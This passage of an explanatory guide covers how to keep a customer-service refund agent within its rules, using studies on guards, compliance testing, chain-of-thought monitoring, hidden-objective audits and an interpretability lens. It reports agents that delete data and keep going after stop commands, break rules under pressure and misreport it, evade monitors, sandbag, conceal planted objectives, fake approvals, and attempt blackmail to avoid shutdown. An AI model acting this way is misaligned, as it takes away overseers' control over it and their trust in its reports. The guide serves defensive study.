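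The freeze evidently didn't remove the agent's ability to delete the data. The remedies Masad announced included automatically separating development and production databases, which can protect the live data whatever the model outputs. Replit was also working on a planning-only mode, in which users could discuss changes with the agent without risk to their code.

An instruction can also disappear before the model uses it. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes a researcher at Meta who asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. According to Huang, the agent's memory system dropped the instruction. The agent began deleting messages and continued after she sent stop commands from her phone, until she ended the process by hand. If the shop's harness shortens long conversations, it could drop a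 rule in the same way.

### The refund rule in the prompt or in code

Moving the rule into code makes it binding but also makes it more expensive and less flexible:

| | Rule in the prompt | Rule in code |
|---|---|---|
| Work needed | One sentence, then many test runs | A guard on every route to the payment, and reliable records of returns and confirmations |
| Early refund | Less likely | Blocked, if the guard and the records are correct |
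| "Fine, whatever" | The model interprets it | The code needs a definite yes, for example from a button |
| Reasonable exceptions | The model may allow them, along with unreasonable ones | Staff need a separate, authorised route |
| New model | The shop has to repeat the tests | The guard stays the same |

A guard that checks too little information can block proper actions. *PolicyGuard* (2026) compares guards that check only a call's arguments with a verifier that reads the whole conversation. The verifier is a separate language model given the company's policy and, in one version, a checklist for each tool. It blocked about half as many calls as the other guards while catching most violations, and it told the agent which step was missing. But because the verifier is also a language model, its verdict can be wrong in ways that a comparison with a warehouse record can't.

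Sometimes the model can't follow a rule because it lacks a fact the rule depends on. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) studies actions that look proper given everything in the model's input but break a company's policy because of information stored elsewhere. If the shop's fraud team has put a hold on an order and the order tool doesn't return the hold, no wording of the prompt will help. A guard could look up the hold before paying.

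The shop should put both conditions of the refund rule in code and also keep the sentence in the prompt. The sentence will probably reduce the number of calls the guard has to block, which saves time and spares customers some confusing replies.

### Estimating compliance from repeated runs

For rules that stay in the prompt, the shop can measure how often the model breaks them. Suppose it runs the agent 300 times in situations where a customer asks for a refund too early, and the agent never pays. If the probability of a violation in each run is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

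(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

A higher rate would have produced at least one violation more than 95% of the time. Lower rates remain quite possible, including some that the shop would find too high. At *p* = 0.5%, for example, all 300 runs would be clean about 22% of the time. For *n* clean runs, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, so lowering it to 0.01% takes about 30,000 clean runs. A single violation in the 300 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

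All 300 runs have to test the rule. If 290 of them were ordinary returns, in which paying was correct, only ten did, and the bound is 26%. Repeating one conversation 300 times gives a bound for that conversation alone. Ten runs of each of 30 conversations are worth between 30 and 300 independent runs. If the wording of the conversation almost completely determines what the model does, they are worth little more than 30, and the bound is closer to 10% than to 1%. If the shop edits the prompt after a violation, it has to start counting again. New conversations are preferable, because the shop has adjusted the prompt to the old ones.

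The shop also has to score the runs correctly. *CXBench* (2026), a set of 120 simulated customer-service tasks, notes that an agent can reach the correct final state by breaking a policy, for example by processing a return without the customer's confirmation. It therefore uses code to check tool permissions and the order of events, and a language model to judge requirements that depend on meaning, such as whether a statement was misleading. Scoring errors matter a lot when the claimed rate is 1%. When Wu and Gong read all 600 of their recorded runs, they changed 32 labels (5.3%) that had been assigned to the test case rather than to the run.

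### When the bound stops applying

The calculation assumes that deployment has the same model, prompt, tools and mix of situations as the test. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, show how much a small change can matter. They gave 12 openly available models office tasks that an agent could complete only by breaking a rule, such as one requiring a second signature before a payment. Nobody was available to approve an exception, so the agent could comply only by leaving the task unfinished and reporting back. Code checked whether the agent had changed the protected item.

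The researchers varied where the rule appeared and whether they pushed the agent to finish. They pushed it by instructing it at the start to complete the task and reminding it up to six times when it stopped early. Each reminder was labeled as coming from the software, not the user.

| Violation rate | Rule in the user's request | Rule in an internal document |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models, no push | 4.7% | 32.2% |
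| Average of 12 models, with push | 8.5% | 43.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, no push | 12.9% | 64.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, with push | 15.5% | 89.7% |

In 98.3% of the document violations with a push, the rule had appeared in a tool's output before the agent first used a work tool. In half of the cases where an agent broke the rule only with a push, it did so before any reminder arrived, so the initial instructions alone were often enough to cause a violation.

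Without a push, Gemma 4 31B, one of the models, broke user-stated rules in three of 194 runs (1.5%), which gives an upper bound of about 4% if the runs are treated as independent. With a push, the rate on the same tasks was 12.4%. The bound was calculated correctly, but it applied to an agent without the extra instructions. If the shop tested its refund agent and later added "Keep going until the customer's problem is solved", it would be relying on a bound for a different agent. With 50 improper refund requests a month, a rate of 1% would mean one wrong payment every two months on average, while 12.4% would mean about six a month.

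These tasks always set the goal against the rule, so the rates don't measure how often agents break rules in ordinary work. They are more useful for comparing conditions, and suggest, for instance, that moving the refund rule from the agent's instructions to a policy document that it looks up could make violations more common. The researchers had a model classify the transcripts of 178 runs with violations. In the largest group, 52 runs, the agent took an exception path, such as an emergency option, after the normal path was blocked. The shop's escalation agent, with its unguarded refund tool, offers such a path.

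The old bound also doesn't apply to a new model. In this study, when the rule was in a document and the test included a push, the violation rate ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b. The shop should stay on one model version if its provider allows this, and repeat the test whenever the version changes.

### How well models follow published specifications

Some developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and train the models to follow them. Studies of these models give a rough idea of how reliably training can make a model follow written rules.

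*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers against documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that set rules for model behavior. GPT-4.1 wrote test prompts for each of 118 statements from those documents, and the researchers kept 20 per statement, 2,360 in total. Language models then judged whether each response complied. For the main measure, a developer's own model both answered and judged. The researchers reasoned that a model should at least satisfy its developer's rules when that developer's model is the judge. Anthropic scored 81.6%, OpenAI 75.9% and Google 64%. These scores are a poor basis for ranking the companies because each had a different document, and Google's was a set of 23 rules from 2022 for an earlier system called Sparrow.

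Some failures were faults in the specification. OpenAI's statement about imminent harm called for a disclaimer and generic advice, so the judges marked responses as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR, which could save a life. Retraining the models to score better on that statement would have made them worse.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's test of whether its models comply with the company's specification. The test covers 225 points in the specification with 596 short conversations, each with a note on what compliance means in that case. People reviewed every conversation and note. GPT-5 Thinking graded each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliant.

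| Model | Compliant |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Part of the improvement over GPT-4o is due to changes in the specification since OpenAI trained the older models. Guo and Wolfe also warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the prompts aren't weighted by importance or by how often such situations occur. The newest model in the table didn't score highest, so developers can't assume that upgrading will improve compliance.

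Neither study can replace the shop's own runs. An average of 87% could include rules that the model always follows and others that it often breaks. The OpenAI test also uses simple, everyday conversations without agents at work, while the refund rule matters most when a customer insists and the agent has a tool that can issue refunds. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* distinguishes such behavioural evidence from evidence about the developer's processes, and finds significant gaps in the available evidence.

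### What the model's stated reasoning can show

Counting violations doesn't explain why any one of them happened. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they reply. In the chain of thought before an early refund, the shop might find "The goods aren't back yet, but paying now would calm the customer down." Researchers call such reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer.

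In a common test of faithfulness, researchers ask a model a question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges it. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a 2025 study by Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often left out the hint's influence, with faithfulness as low as 25% for some types of hint. A later analysis of 12 open models found acknowledgements in 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. That analysis counted keywords, which can miss a paraphrase or count a passing mention, but the gap is large enough to suggest that developers should read the reasoning as well as the final answer.

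A model's reasoning can acknowledge some kinds of influence on its answers and leave out others. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logical puzzles and its reasoning acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases where a hint in the question changed a model's answer, but the model wrote that it saw no hint.

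Other experiments change the reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into a chain of thought and measures whether they affect what follows. If the answer stays the same, the written steps probably didn't determine it. The paper links the result to the task's difficulty. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites related findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, and that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Declining an early refund isn't hard, so the model may not need written steps to do it, and any steps it writes may explain little about its choice.

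The best argument for reading an agent's reasoning is that the problem often appears there in plain words. In a sample from Lee and colleagues' study, the agent had written down the rule before breaking it in 87 of 98 document violations with a push. Anyone reading this reasoning during the run would have had good reason to step in. The final reports were less useful because they often didn't disclose the violation.

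The case against relying on a model's chain of thought is that a clean one proves little, and newer models may make this problem worse. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the model had lower monitorability than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that bad behaviour was harder to detect by reading its chain of thought. Astra was better able to control what it wrote there and less likely to include incriminating information. In tests that pushed it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes escaped detection during sabotage tasks.

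OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor overall. OpenAI also found no sign of hidden messages within ordinary-looking reasoning. The findings therefore don't show that Astra hides its reasons when it handles refunds, but they do make the absence of anything suspicious in the text weaker evidence that nothing suspicious happened. Fortune (2026) reports that safety experts also worry about Astra's design, which uses looped Transformers (networks that pass information through the same layers repeatedly). They fear that other companies will take the technique further, until nobody can read a model's reasoning steps at all.

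The shop can test a stated reason without trusting it. Suppose the reasoning before an early refund contains "the customer is upset". A developer can restore the conversation to that point with a test payment account, run it 50 times, then remove the angry sentences and run it another 50 times. If the agent pays in 12 of the first 50 runs and 1 of the second 50, the anger probably matters, whether or not the reasoning mentions it. This test shows what makes such refunds more likely, but not why the agent issued the original one.

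### Searching for a planted objective

A model could also have a tendency that no one has thought to test for. In 2025, Anthropic held an "auditing game" to find out whether investigators could find such a tendency. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how four human teams examined a model with a hidden objective. The organisers had trained the model to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a language model's replies during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. For example, it would add chocolate to a recipe because it had learned that reward models favour recipes with chocolate.

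Three of the four teams identified the objective, according to Techzine. They studied the model's internal activity, experimented with prompts and analysed training data. Techzine also reports that automated agents Anthropic built for such audits uncovered up to 42% of hidden traits in some tests, but had trouble with behaviour that appears only in specific contexts.

An audit like this could reveal a general tendency in the shop's agent, such as favouring whatever earns a good customer rating. That tendency could help explain a particular refund, but only if the developer showed that it affected that conversation, for instance by removing any mention of ratings and running the conversation again.

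The game is encouraging because people found something that the model had learned to conceal. But it involved a single planted objective, and the organisers knew what it was. When a shop's auditors find nothing, they can't tell whether there was nothing to find or whether they missed something, as the fourth team did. Some of the methods also require training data and access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial model usually lack.

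### Reading words from inside the model

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, present a way to look for concepts that a model is using but hasn't written down. A language model processes each token through a series of layers, and after each layer it has a long list of numbers, called an activation. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, turns an activation into a ranked list of words:

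1. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in the activation would affect the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. They average this over 1,000 texts, which gives a matrix *J* for the layer.
2. To read an activation *h*, they multiply it by *J*. This estimates what the activation contributes to the final layer in a typical context.
3. They then apply the model's own last step, which converts a final-layer activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

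lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*Jh*)).

Here *W* is the model's matrix for converting activations into token scores, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The words with the highest probabilities are those the activation generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

The researchers checked that these words matter to the model's output. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When they replaced the part of the activation for soccer with the part for rugby, the model answered "Rugby".

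In one safety test of Claude Opus 4.6, the model had a sub-agent approve its action and then treated the approval as if a person had given it. The lens showed "fake" and "fraud" while the model wrote the message, and "unsafe" while it acted. In another test, the model replaced a tool's wrong output with the correct value without disclosing the change, and the lens showed "hiding" and "secret". If the refund agent invented a customer's confirmation, similar words in the lens before the payment would suggest that the model had represented the confirmation as false rather than misread the customer.

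Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to the model from the auditing game. The words "reward" and "bias" were among the lens's top 25 words at the start of the model's replies, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" They never appeared for a comparison model without the planted objective. But the researchers knew which two words to count. An auditor who didn't know would have to notice them among the other words on the list, and may not have a comparison model.

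In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 faced a scenario in which it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, and it didn't attempt this in any of 180 runs. If the runs were independent, the upper bound on its blackmail rate would be 1.7%. While the model read the scenario, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers suppressed those concepts inside the model, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%). That figure doesn't estimate how the model would behave in real use, because the researchers had altered its internals. But the result shows that a model's behaviour in a test can depend partly on recognising the test, and more runs of the same test wouldn't correct for that.

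The lens is useful because it doesn't depend on what the model writes. It also takes little compute, since each layer needs only one matrix multiplication once *J* is known. Besides reading the list, a developer can suppress a concept and check whether the refund still occurs.

One reason not to rely on the lens is that its list is incomplete. The lens describes a part of the activations that accounts for less than 10% of their variation. Much of the rest appears to be routine processing such as grammar, but the researchers found that well-practised tasks can run without the concepts the lens detects, and they warn that a thoroughly trained bad habit might do the same. The lens can show only concepts that fit in a single token, and some of its lists make no sense to people. It also doesn't show how the concepts relate. A list with "refund", "angry" and "forbidden" could come from a model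 that is about to pay a refund or refuse one. Gurnee and colleagues therefore don't claim that monitoring these concepts is enough.

A shop that uses a model through a provider's interface usually can't compute such a list, because the calculation needs the model's activations. It could run an openly available model instead, and J-lens readings have been published for some of these. But those readings would describe the open model, so the shop would learn something about its own refunds only if it used that model to decide them.
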